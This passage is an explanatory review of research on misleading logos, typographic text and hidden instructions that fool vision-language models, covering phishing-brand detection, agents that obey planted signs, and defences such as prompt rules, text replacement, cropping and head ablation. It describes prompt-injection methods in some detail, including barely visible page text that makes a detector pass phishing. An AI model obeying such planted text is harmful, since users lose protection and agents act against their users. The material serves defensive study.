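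In a field study of 10,000 pages from web traffic in Singapore, the detector flagged 699, of which 681 were phishing. Li and colleagues checked only the flagged pages, so the number of phishing pages it missed is unknown.

An attacker can defeat the text step by serving the whole page as a single image, which leaves no words in the HTML. In a test on 200 phishing pages, this lowered the language model's accuracy at naming the brand from 81% to 5%. GPT-4V, which could also process the screenshot, raised accuracy to 60%. A detector that combines logos with text therefore needs to read the text in the screenshot as well as in the code.

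### Language models that recognise the brand

A generative VLM can name a brand from a screenshot without a stored collection of logos. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested this on 19,131 phishing pages from 2024, which imitated 253 brands. The table shows how often four of the models named the right brand from different inputs, with the randomness of their answers set to the minimum:

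| Input | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 94.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Cropped logos | 82.7% | 83.8% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| HTML | 68.1% | 71.9% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Address | 28.8% | 30.2% | 14.0% | 25.9% |
| Screenshot and address | 93.8% | 94.6% | 87.1% | 63.5% |
| Screenshot, address and HTML | 91.8% | 93.7% | 85.0% | 74.2% |

Three of the four models did best with the screenshot, while Gemini did almost equally well with the screenshot and with the address. The lower accuracy on cropped logos doesn't prove that the models are bad at recognising logos, because about 11% of the pages had no logo. Those pages may account for much of GPT-4.1's 11-point gap between screenshots and cropped logos.

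When the models named the wrong brand from a logo, their explanations often mentioned its colour or style. Such words appeared in 84.6% of GPT-4.1's failures, and in one case the model took Facebook for Microsoft because of the logo's colours. Ji and Kim link logo failures to colour and style from these word counts, but the counts do not establish a cause. Any description of a logo is likely to mention colour, and the models often used such words when discussing logos generally.

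The recolouring test on Phishpedia is better evidence that colour can cause failures, but Phishpedia works differently from a VLM. An operator can find out whether colour affects a particular VLM by testing it on the same logos in their usual and altered colours.

The researchers also asked the models whether each page was phishing, giving them its screenshot, HTML and address. GPT-4.1 flagged 93.9% of the phishing pages and Gemini 90.5%, compared with 43.2% for Phishpedia with an extended list. Of 243 legitimate pages, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged seven, Gemini 15 and Phishpedia three. These language models are old as of October 2026, and newer ones may do better. However, because the models read the whole page, an attacker can add content to it that is meant to mislead them.

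### Instructions hidden in the page

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested web page text that visitors are unlikely to notice but a language model will process, such as a claim that the page is part of a training exercise. This attack uses written instructions rather than logos, but it can change which brand the model names.

In one test, the researchers put barely visible text into 40 imitation login pages and asked the models to name the brand from the screenshot. The attack succeeded on five pages with GPT-5, two with Grok 4 Fast, and one each with Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. The sample is too small to rank the models. In some successful attacks, the model named an invented organisation from the barely visible text. No domain list would include that organisation, so the rule in *KnowPhish* would let the page pass.

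The team also added hidden text to 25 real phishing pages, making 225 altered versions. Every model had recognised all the original pages as phishing. An attack counted as successful if the detector no longer returned a valid phishing verdict, so refusals and unusable answers also counted as successes.

The researchers' defence, InjectDefuser, gives the model an instruction to treat everything on the page as untrusted and a list of the brand's legitimate domains, then checks the format of the answer. The table compares it with a minimal prompt. The false alarms come from a separate set of 250 rarely visited legitimate websites.

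| Model | Attacks that succeeded: minimal prompt | Attacks that succeeded: with defence | False alarms: minimal prompt | False alarms: with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence worked well with GPT-5. With Gemma, it provided protection but also flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites. The rates are for all three measures together, so they do not show how much the domain list contributed. The model still made the comparison itself, so hidden text could influence that step too.

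### Checking the domain outside the model

It is safer to use the model only to identify the brand and have ordinary software compare the domains. Hidden text could then change which brand the model names, but it could not make the software accept account-check.example as a Harbour Bank domain.

In the 2024 evaluation by Ji and colleagues, Phishpedia flagged 7.3% of the pages when they had unaltered logos and the real addresses. When the researchers changed only the addresses to lookalikes, it flagged 67.7%. The screenshots were the same, so the domain check accounts for the difference.

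Some lookalikes pass because Phishpedia and PhishIntention compare only the main name in the address and ignore its ending. If Harbour Bank owns harbourbank.example, a fake with the same name and a different ending would pass. Comparing the complete registered domain closes this gap. The software also has to split addresses correctly. Barclays has its own ending, ".barclays", and the tool the researchers examined treated "home" as the site's name in home.barclays.

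It is also best not to give the model the address. In Ji and Kim's tests, providing it along with the screenshot barely affected the two commercial models but lowered Llama's accuracy from 89.3% to 63.5%. About half of Llama's failures when given both were refusals to answer.

The check's accuracy depends on its list of domains. Missing domains caused 43.3% of the false alarms that Li and colleagues examined in the *KnowPhish* detector, and wrongly identified brands caused 45.4%. They had tried to complete the list by looking for other domains with the same registered owner, but owner information was available for at most 27% of the popular domains they searched. They also accepted the domains of parent companies and subsidiaries because Meta's logo, for example, may legitimately appear on Facebook's website.

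If the list is built from Wikidata, an attacker could get a fake domain into it by editing a brand's Wikidata entry. The researchers therefore propose checking every new domain against lists of known phishing sites, but this will not catch a domain that nobody has reported yet. For the most frequently imitated brands, an operator could ask the companies for their domains.

Even a perfect list of legitimate domains cannot expose a fake page on the brand's own domain. This could happen if someone breaks into the brand's website, or if the brand is a hosting company and the fake is on a customer's page.

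### When no brand is found

The detector in *KnowPhish* treats a page as benign if it cannot identify a brand. This rule suits the many ordinary pages that imitate nobody, but it was also the largest source of missed phishing. Of the 655 phishing pages the detector missed, 53.8% passed because it could not identify a brand from either the logo or the text. These pages made up about 7% of all the phishing pages in the test.

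Blocking every page a model is unsure about would be worse. When Ji and Kim allowed the models to answer "uncertain", GPT-4.1 did so for 5.2% of phishing pages and 22.2% of legitimate ones. Treating "uncertain" as "phishing" would have raised its detection rate from 93.9% to 99.1%, but it would also have raised the share of legitimate pages blocked from 2.9% to 25.1%.

"No brand found" should therefore be a separate result that leads to a further check. Restricting these checks to pages that ask for login details can keep their number manageable. In the Singapore field study, the *KnowPhish* detector found 62 more phishing pages without this restriction, but it also raised 112 more false alarms. In the main test, the restriction caused 30.2% of the missed phishing pages. Some of those pages showed only a button leading to a login form elsewhere.

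The further check could be an online search for the unknown brand. DynaPhish, an earlier system, does this when a logo is not on its list. In the Singapore study, Phishpedia combined with DynaPhish found 481 phishing pages, compared with 333 when Phishpedia used the *KnowPhish* database, partly because the search covered little-known brands missing from Wikidata. But the combination also raised 102 false alarms instead of 20 and took about 6 seconds per page instead of 0.16. In the main test, it found only 37.2% of the 5,000 phishing pages, compared with 72.8% with the database. It often missed pages because the logo on the fake page differed from the one on the brand's current website.

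Running the search only on pages that ask for login details and match no known brand would limit the delay, although none of these studies tested that combination. If the search also fails, the system can warn visitors that it could not confirm who runs the page. On the fake Harbour Bank page, the warning would appear before the customer typed a password, even if the detector had never seen the blue anchor.

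## Defences that leave the model unchanged

Many operators cannot retrain the VLM they use, often because a supplier runs it. They can still control the question, the picture the model receives and what the system does with the answer. The domain check in phishing detection is one such defence, but it depends on a record of each brand's real addresses. Most tasks have no such record, so researchers have looked for ways to weaken a symbol's influence on the answer itself.

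### Telling the model to report only visible text

The simplest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt. In their work on textless logos, Li and colleagues told the models to "extract only text you can visually read". They also tried OCR-constrained decoding, which limits a model's output to tokens (words or pieces of words) that OCR has detected in the picture. A language model writes by giving every token a probability and then choosing one, and constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero.

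Li and colleagues report that both measures failed and that models kept producing brand names that were not written in the logos. They give no figures for either measure. Yet their abstract and conclusion recommend OCR-guided decoding as a promising direction.

The second failure is puzzling because a strict restriction should make it almost impossible. Suppose a VLM is shown the golden arches without any text and gives "McDonald's" a probability of 70%, "NONE" 20% and everything else 10%. If OCR finds no characters and the system then permits only "NONE", the model has to answer "NONE". OCR may have mistaken the emblem for letters, the system may have lifted the restriction when OCR returned an empty list, or the allowed word pieces may have been enough to spell "McDonald's". Li and colleagues don't say which of these happened. The fault may therefore lie in their version of the method,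 and their recommendation could still be sound, but an operator has no measured result to rely on.

A strict version would also prevent the VLM from correcting the OCR program's mistakes, since the VLM could only choose among words that OCR had found. Running OCR separately and comparing its text with the model's is simpler.

Checking a model's reported text against OCR output can catch false claims of visible text, as far as the OCR is accurate. Suppose a model is given 1,000 logos, 500 of them without text, and reports text in 265 of those 500. If OCR correctly finds no characters in 95% of the 265, the check catches 252 errors and misses 13. But if OCR also fails on 10% of the 500 logos with lettering, perhaps because the script is ornate, the check could reject 50 correct transcriptions. When the outputs differ, it is therefore better to read the logo again than to delete the text.

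Allowing small differences between the two readings would reduce these rejections but let other errors through. If a counterfeit shoe is labelled "Adibas" and the VLM transcribes it as "Adidas", only one letter differs, so a tolerant comparison accepts the VLM's mistake. Storing the OCR program's text instead of the VLM's avoids this.

An OCR check does nothing, however, about a textless logo that changes a moderation verdict, because there is no false text to catch.

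### Describing the symbol in the prompt

Artifact-aware prompting tells the model what has been added to the picture. Earlier researchers had weakened typographic attacks on CLIP by including the planted word in the candidate labels, for example changing "a photo of a dog" to "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". In Web Artifact Attacks, Qraitem and colleagues extended the idea to graphics. OCR extracts any text, a detector looks for logos and other symbols, and a captioning model describes them in neutral terms, such as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". The system then adds the description to the prompt. LLaVA can write its own descriptions, so the researchers asked it to describe any text or graphics in the picture.

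The simplified backpack example shows why this can work with CLIP. With the coffee logo added, the picture's vector was (0.8, 0.9), and "coffee cup" scored 0.75 against 0.66 for "backpack". If the words "with a coffee logo" add 0.5 to the second entry of both label vectors, "backpack" becomes (1, 0.5) and "coffee cup" becomes (0, 1.5). "Backpack" now scores higher, at 0.93 against 0.75, because its vector reflects both the bag and the logo, while the "coffee cup" vector still reflects only coffee.

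Adding a description of the logo to the label prompts works only if it shifts the labels' embeddings in the same direction as the logo shifted the image's. If the logo contains a word, that word is easy to repeat in the prompt. If it has no text, a description such as "a green circle with a white star" may be accurate but miss the association that misleads the model.

Artifact-aware prompting lowered attack success by up to 15%, and it helped least against textless graphics. Qraitem and colleagues describe the reduction as "relative to standard prompts", which could mean percentage points or a proportion. An attack that had succeeded on 60% of pictures would fall to 45% if they mean percentage points and 51% if they mean a proportion, so most of the successful attacks would still work in either case.

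Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested a version of this prompting on four generative VLMs, using pictures with misleading written words. The model first inspected the picture for suspicious text or logos, then answered the question with its findings in the prompt. They measured two rates:

recovery rate = attack-induced errors that the defence corrects / all attack-induced errors

harm rate = correct answers under attack that the defence makes wrong / all correct answers under attack

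An error is attack-induced if the model answered correctly before the text was added. Prompting corrected 18.8% to 29.2% of these errors, with harm rates of 2.3% to 13.0%.

With Qwen2.5-VL, prompting corrected 18.8% of the answers that an attack had made wrong, but spoiled 6.3% of those that the attack had left intact. If a model answered 900 clean pictures correctly and an attack made it wrong on 400 of them, prompting at these rates would correct about 75 answers and spoil about 32. Prompting lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 72.7% to 71.9%. Asking a model to look for misleading text may give that text more weight.

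### Cropping the picture or masking the logo

Qraitem and colleagues included two defences in SLANT that alter the input image. The first, ten-crop averaging, takes a crop from each corner and one from the centre, then adds a mirror image of each. The model scores all ten crops, and the system averages the scores for each label. If a logo appears in only a few crops, the scores from the others can outweigh its effect.

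With the scores from the backpack example, and a logo that appears only in the top-left crop and its mirror image, the calculation is:

| Crops | Number | "Backpack" | "Coffee cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the logo | 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Without the logo | 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average | 10 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Averaging restores the right answer. But if the attacker puts a logo in every corner, eight crops contain a logo and only the two central crops are clean. The averages become 0.69 for "backpack" and 0.72 for "coffee cup", and the attack succeeds.

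A single logo can also defeat the method if it is near the middle of the picture. If each crop covers seven eighths of the picture's width and height, anything within the middle three quarters of both appears in all ten crops, and averaging does not reduce its effect. In SLANT's tests, the logos were only in the corners, where cropping is most likely to remove them. A logo on the chest of someone standing in the middle of a photograph would be much harder to crop out.

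The second defence uses OWLv2, a detector that finds objects from a written description, to locate logos and then covers them with black patches. It can mask a logo anywhere in the picture, but the detector may miss abstract designs or unfamiliar emblems. Masking is also unsuitable for product auditing, where the logo is part of the evidence.

Both defences recovered some of the lost performance, though in some cases a large gap remained. Masking did better than cropping on hateful memes. A meme's meaning often depends on a combination of words and images across the whole picture, and a crop can cut off half a sentence. Even when nobody had added a logo, cropping lowered the share of hateful memes that the classifiers caught.

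Cropping generally worked better than masking on ImageNet photographs. The object usually occupies a limited part of the picture, so most crops still show enough of it to recognise. Cropping also does not require locating the logo, whereas masking depends on the detector finding it.

The results for judgements about people are less clear. Cropping and masking performed about equally well on CLIP overall, but cropping worked much better for "selfish" and masking for "arrogant". On LLaVA, cropping was more effective. An operator therefore has to test both defences on the question the system will answer, including on pictures without added logos. Cropping also takes ten model calls instead of one. If a commercial VLM returns only written answers, the system has no scores to average and would have to take a vote among the answers.

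### Removing an optimised logo

LoSA's logos are harder to deal with because a program has tuned their colours, size and position. Zhang and colleagues tested three removal methods based on work on digital watermarks. One received the position of the logo's centre, another received no information about its geometry, and the third received its shape and size. The table shows how often the models still gave the attacker's target:

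| Information given to the defence | Visible picture | Infrared picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence applied | 66.05% | 64.47% | 64.47% |
| Logo's centre | 63.42% | 59.47% | 56.84% |
| None | 56.58% | 43.16% | 38.95% |
| Logo's shape and size | 51.84% | 26.84% | 21.84% |

The last column overstates how well the defences would work for most operators. LoSA counts as successful only if it misleads both models, so protecting the infrared model is enough to stop it. For a system with only an ordinary camera, the relevant results are in the first column, where the attack still worked on more than half of the pictures even with the best defence.

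That defence also used information that an operator would rarely have. The method that used no geometric information is closer to the situation of an operator who does not know which logo to expect, and it lowered attack success on visible pictures by less than 10 percentage points. Unexpectedly, it did better than the method that used the logo's centre, so the three methods differ in more than the amount of information they used.

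A defence that stops a model from giving the attacker's target answer does not always restore the correct one. With the strongest defence, both models still gave a wrong answer for 31.84% of the pairs, including the 21.84% where both gave the target answer. Zhang and colleagues applied the defences to finished attack images, so the optimiser could not adapt to them. They report no results for clean pictures, and a removal method that often damages clean pictures could do more harm than good.

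### Replacing words and comparing answers

Lu and colleagues propose QuISE, which replaces suspicious text with harmless text. They based it on an experiment with 600 attacked pictures, in which two VLMs answered an average of 57.08% of the questions correctly. Changing the text's appearance, such as its font or contrast, raised the average to 64.64%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised it to 86.57%, close to the 88.92% on clean pictures.

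A second experiment compared replacement words. Words unrelated to the question worked best, and whether they suited the picture made little difference. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, replacing a planted "red" with "blue" leaves another misleading answer in the picture, whereas an unrelated word such as "theory" can't be mistaken for an answer.

The defence treats every picture the same way, without first deciding whether someone has attacked it:

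1. The VLM lists the text it can see, and an OCR program locates each piece.
2. The VLM selects the pieces that could affect its answer.
3. The system makes two copies of the picture and replaces those pieces with different unrelated words in each.
4. The VLM answers the question for both copies.
5. If the two answers are valid and identical, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture.

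If an image shows an apple with a note that reads "iPod", the note might read "theory" in one copy and "justice" in the other. When the question is what the object is, the model should answer "apple" for both copies, and the system accepts that answer. When the question is what the note says, the model should give two different answers, so the system uses the original answer, "iPod". The comparison therefore protects some of the text that a user wants the model to read.

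On 8,558 attacked pictures, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks, depending on the model, with harm rates of 0.5% to 1.1%. In the earlier example with 400 errors and 500 correct answers, the rates for Qwen2.5-VL would mean about 296 corrections and four new errors. On the hardest set, where a VLM had helped to choose the misleading text, QuISE raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 4.5% to 39.2%, so the model was still wrong more than half the time.

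The harm rate covers only attacked pictures, so it leaves out the main drawback, which is lower performance on clean ones. On clean pictures with questions about the text, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80.49% of its normal performance. The two copies can lead to the same wrong answer, for instance if the model guesses a bottle's brand from its shape after the label has changed. With a single copy, the model would have kept only 40.46%. Requiring three copies to agree raised the figure to 83.24% but led to slightly fewer recoveries. On tasks that required no reading, QuISE changed none of 9,006 answers from right to wrong.

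A photo service that names objects could therefore use QuISE with little loss, but one that reads receipts would perform much worse with it. Editing each picture also takes at least six model calls, including those that find the text and check the replacement words.

QuISE doesn't protect against a symbol without text, because it edits only regions where OCR has found characters. If OCR finds none, the system skips the editing and returns the original answer. It does so even if the VLM falsely reports seeing a brand name, because OCR has no location for that name. If a logo combines an emblem with lettering, QuISE may replace the lettering but leave the emblem in both copies of the image. The emblem could then cause the same wrong answer twice, and the system would accept it.

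An operator could try the same comparison with symbols by using a logo detector to find the logo and replacing it with two different invented ones. Lu and colleagues did not test this. This method would miss any symbol the detector missed, and it would need a separate rule for questions about the logo itself.

### Separating reading from deciding

The defences so far remove or discount added words and symbols. An agent, a system that uses a model to plan and carry out actions, cannot always do that. A self-driving car has to obey a "Road closed" sign even if its passenger has told it to drive on, but it should ignore an advertisement that says "Turn right". In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of telling the two apart "trust-boundary confusion".

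In one study, seven VLMs were given image-editing and household tasks in which the picture contained a sign, either a helpful notice, such as a copyright warning, or a misleading instruction. A sign counted as followed if the agent's plan moved closer to the sign's goal than to the user's. Most of the models could read the signs but did not always respond to them sensibly. In one set of tests, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading signs, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones.

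One defence calls the same VLM three times with different instructions. The first call, the observation agent, lists all text, watermarks and symbols in the picture without judging them. The second, the judgment agent, compares this list with the user's request and some safety rules for the task, then labels the sign helpful or misleading. The third, the execution agent, plans the action. It follows a helpful sign instead of the user's request, and is instructed to ignore a misleading one.

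The table shows the percentage of misleading signs followed, then the percentage of helpful signs followed. A good defence makes the first number low and the second high.

| Model | No defence | Observation only | Judgment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 / 65.0 | 2.4 / 70.7 | 1.8 / 97.0 | 0.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 21.3 | 2.9 / 66.0 | 0.0 / 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 / 45.3 | 36.0 / 52.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 100.0 |
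| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 / 9.3 | 29.1 / 28.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 / 2.0 | 5.8 / 1.7 | 3.1 / 70.7 | 0.7 / 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 0.1 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 38.0 |

The transcription and judgment steps work much better together than separately. Chang and colleagues write that observation (the transcription step) alone moderately suppressed misleading behaviour, but their figures show this only for GPT-4o. The other six models followed misleading signs more often, and Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0%. Copying a planted instruction from the picture into the prompt can make a model more likely to obey it, so an operator who adds a transcription step should add the judgment step at the same time.

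In the study's tests on a GPT-4o image-editing agent, a simple filter that removed all embedded instructions stopped every misleading one but also removed every helpful notice. Across seven ways of presenting the text, the three-step defence let through 0.67% to 5.33% of misleading instructions and preserved 80.67% to 100% of helpful notices.

The three-agent defence was much weaker against pixel noise computed with full access to a Qwen model's weights. Without a defence, the noise produced the attacker's plan in 85–94% of cases, and the three agents reduced this only to 34–56%. The first agent had no readable sign to report. Recompressing the picture as a JPEG reduced the rate to 3–8%. Recompression works by destroying fine detail, so it would do little to a visible logo.

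Chang and colleagues also tried the defence in a few scenes that were more realistic. A robot arm guided by GPT-4o ignored a handwritten wet-paint warning and moved a toy, but with the defence it raised an alert. In a simulated drone landing, a planted sign described a crowded roof as safe, but the defended system detected the people and chose another roof. These are single cases, with no success rates. Making three calls in a row may also take too long for a moving vehicle.

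The drone could check the sign's claim against what else was in view, but a copyright notice gives an agent nothing similar to check. All such notices counted as helpful in the tests, so a defended agent that obeys nearly all of them would probably also obey a false one. Anyone could then block a legitimate edit by writing a false notice on the picture. The researchers expect attackers to exploit official-sounding wording.

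Logos raise a different problem because they usually contain no instructions. The observation agent might report a small sportswear logo, and the judgment agent might correctly classify it as irrelevant. But the execution agent still receives the image with the logo in it, and an instruction to ignore the logo does not remove its effect on the image encoder. The system would have to mask the logo before the final call, with the same risk of missing it or hiding something important.

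For signs that do give instructions, an outside record can sometimes show whether to follow them when the picture alone doesn't. A car could compare a road-closure sign with current traffic data, and an editing service could look up a picture's licence. If the record doesn't have the answer, the safer choice depends on the action. The car can stop and ask its passenger, and the editing service can save the edit as a draft until someone confirms the rights.

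## Defences that change the model

An operator who has a model's weights can try to weaken the model's association between a symbol and a concept instead of working around it. Most research on this concerns written words in CLIP. Li and colleagues tried it on logos without text by switching off part of the projector in LLaVA-1.6, whose weights are public.

### Switching off 32 coordinates

LLaVA's projector passes visual tokens to the language model, and each one is a vector with thousands of entries, or coordinates. Li and colleagues looked for the coordinates that best predict when the model will falsely report text, then removed them:

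1. Show the model textless logos and record whether it reports text for each one.
2. Average each picture's visual tokens into a single vector, z̄.
3. Fit a sparse logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts from z̄ how likely the model is to report text.
4. Select the 32 coordinates with the largest weights, whether positive or negative.
5. Set those coordinates to zero in every visual token before the language model receives it.
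6. Repeat the last step with 32 random coordinates as a control.

The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z̄ + b))

Here p is the predicted probability of a false report, w contains one weight per coordinate, and b is a constant. The regression is called sparse because fitting it with a penalty on large weights pushes most weights to exactly zero. Li and colleagues chose 32 coordinates because the benefit levelled off there.

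Suppose a projector has only four coordinates, and a picture of the golden arches produces the visual tokens (0.2, 1.8, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.6, 1.4, 0.1, 0.8). Their average is (0.4, 1.6, 0.3, 0.6). If the fitted weights are (0, 2, 0, 0.5) and b is −2, the sum in the exponent is 3.2 + 0.3 − 2 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. The second coordinate has the largest weight, so the ablation zeroes it, which changes the tokens to (0.2, 0, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.6, 0, 0.1, 0.8) and lowers the predicted probability to 15%. Zeroing the third coordinate instead would leave the probability at 82%, because its weight is 0.

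The arithmetic guarantees that fall, so the real test is whether the language model stops reporting text when it receives the altered tokens. In many cases it did. The hallucination rate on textless logos fell by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logos made of lettering fell by 3.2 points. Removing random coordinates changed the results by less than 1 point.

In the main logo test, LLaVA-1.6 reported text in 66.1% of textless logos and correctly transcribed 99.5% of logos with text. If those were the starting points, the ablated model still reported text in about 36.5% of textless logos, and its transcription errors rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. For a system that processes only these two kinds of logo, and where both errors are equally serious, the ablation would then reduce the total number of errors only if less than about 90% of the logos contained text.

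The reduction in hallucination is too large to be due to chance. Its margin of error would be about 9 points with 200 logos, the upper end of the paper's sample sizes. The 3.2-point loss is less certain, because with 200 logos the true loss could be anything from almost nothing to 6 points.

### Influence without a full explanation

The ablation shows that the selected coordinates influence false reports of text, but not that the projector creates the link between a logo and a name. The image encoder might already have made the link, with the projector only passing it on. The ablation would then block the link without showing where it came from. The language model may contribute too, because units inside a language model can also turn image features into words. More than a third of textless logos still triggered false text after the ablation, so other coordinates or components must be involved.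 Li and colleagues describe the result as short of full causal proof.

The random control could also have been stricter. Some coordinates may usually be close to zero, so setting them to zero removes very little. A better control would choose random coordinates about as active as the 32 selected ones. If removing those random coordinates also reduced hallucination, the reduction might occur because the model becomes more cautious whenever it loses a strong signal.

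Models can hallucinate brand names without being attacked, and Li and colleagues did not test the ablation against attacks, such as pasting a logo onto another picture to change its caption or moderation verdict. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for symbols that work through the coordinates that the ablation leaves intact.

They also did not measure whether the ablated model could still identify brands. The ablation could have weakened that ability too, so an operator who tries this method should include the brand question from the minimal test, with brands that were not used to select the coordinates.

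### Early defences against written words

Research on how CLIP responds to written words goes back further. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier defences, all of which require training. One learns a transformation of CLIP's output vector. Another, PAINT, retrains CLIP on artificial typographic attacks, then blends the new weights with the original ones to preserve the model's other abilities.

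The third, Defense-Prefix, does not change CLIP's weights. It learns an artificial word that the system inserts before each class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [prefix] dog". The method works only when the system compares pictures with class names, so it cannot protect a generative VLM.

### Removing the heads that read

More recent methods look for the parts of the encoder that transmit written words. Many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and represent each patch as a vector. An additional vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches through attention heads and eventually becomes CLIP's vector for the whole picture. Each layer has several heads, and each head gives every patch a weight that determines how much it copies from that patch. A head that puts most of its weight on patches containing letters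 may be helping the model to read.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched for such heads by adding text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring what share of each head's attention to patches fell on the text. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to text patches, 0.3 to other patches and 0.1 to the class token itself would score 0.6/0.9, or 67%. Most heads did not attend disproportionately to text, and the few with very high scores were all in the second half of the network.

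A head with high attention does not necessarily cause errors, so the researchers tested the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. They blocked each head from writing to the class token and kept the block only if CLIP then classified more attacked pictures correctly. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by 1 percentage point or ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. Depending on the model, they blocked between 8 and 29 heads, at most about a tenth of the total.

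In tests on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the largest gain in accuracy on attacked pictures was 22.06 points, from 46.70% to 68.76%. The same model's accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1 point. The method also helped a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one set of pictures, misleading words lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

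This defence also makes the models worse at reading text. When they had to pick the word shown in a picture from a short list, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Across all models and both list lengths, accuracy fell by roughly 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore advise against using the altered models for anything that benefits from reading text.

A simpler defence, which uses OCR to find text and then blurs it, beat head removal for all five CLIP models on the same attacked pictures. The models scored 68.5% to 80.8% with blurring, compared with 66.8% to 78.6% after head removal, and combining the two brought almost no further gain. However, blurring requires an OCR pass for every picture, while removing heads is a one-time change. The test pictures also had text overlaid in computer fonts, which OCR can find more easily than handwriting or a distorted sign.

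### Suppressing single features

Removing a whole head is a blunt measure if that head also carries useful information. Joseph and colleagues tried to suppress smaller units, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + f₃n₃ + …

Here x is the internal vector, each n is a feature's fixed direction, each f is that feature's activation, meaning how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Training encourages most activations to be zero. Researchers can look at the pictures that activate a feature most, guess what it represents, and set its activation to zero to see what changes.

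In the backpack example, suppose a vector midway through the encoder contains 0.8 of a "backpack" feature, 0.6 of a "cup" feature and 0.3 of a "coffee logo" feature. Later layers add the logo feature to the cup feature, which produces the final vector (0.8, 0.9) and the wrong answer, "cup". If the operator sets the logo feature to zero before this addition, the final vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the answer is "backpack" again. After the addition, the operator could no longer separate the logo's contribution from the real cup's.

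Joseph and colleagues report that suppression worked best in the middle layers and achieved state-of-the-art results against typographic attacks. Later researchers described those results as comparable to those of Defense-Prefix, but left the method out of their tests because the available code was limited.

Only a minority of features give an operator much control over CLIP's answers. Of the 12,000 features tested in one late layer, 1,322 had a clear effect on the answer when changed. A single patch also activated hundreds of features, so switching off one may leave others that carry similar information.

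One advantage of the method for logos is that a feature does not have to represent text. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed features for blond hair to stop hair colour from influencing a model's judgement of gender. An operator could similarly try to find and suppress a feature that responds to a troublesome emblem. This would be a new application, and would help only with emblems the operator already knew about.

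### Finding the heads with less data

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures because it has to check whether removing each head makes the answers more accurate. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, avoid most of that work by scoring heads using unlabelled pictures with added text.

Their method draws random directions in the space of a head's output and asks which patches push the output in each direction. The contribution of patch j is

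Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

Aⱼ is the head's attention to the patch, Vⱼ is how far the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. A patch scores highly if the head attends to it and its content points further in that direction than average.

Suppose a head divides its attention between three patches in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values of V are 2.0, 1.6 and 0.1. F is then 1.5, and the contributions are 0.25, 0.03 and −0.28. The method counts negative contributions as zero. If only the first patch contains text, the average contribution is 0.25 for text and 0.015 for the other two patches. The text score is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.015), or 94%.

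The method averages each head's score over many directions and pictures, selects the heads that score well above the others in their layer, and redirects their attention from the patches to the class token. Finding the heads takes 1,280 pictures and less than a minute on one data-centre processor. Accuracy rose by up to 36.1 points on attacked pictures and fell by an average of about 0.5 points on clean ones.

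The same group's other method replaces random directions with features from sparse networks trained separately for each head. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a feature for an object, such as a duck, tends to respond to pictures that resemble each other, whereas a feature for text responds to book covers, street signs and watermarked photographs, which have little else in common. Heads whose features respond to such mixed collections are therefore likely to be processing text. Scoring heads this way requires neither labels nor added text.

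The largest gain was 46.9 points, on a set of fewer than 200 photographs of objects with misleading notes. The faster method gained 36.1 points with the same CLIP model and the same collection of photographs, but accuracy before the defence was higher in that study, at 46.1% compared with 39.4%. After the defences, accuracy was 82.2% with the faster method and 86.2% with the other, a difference of 4 points.

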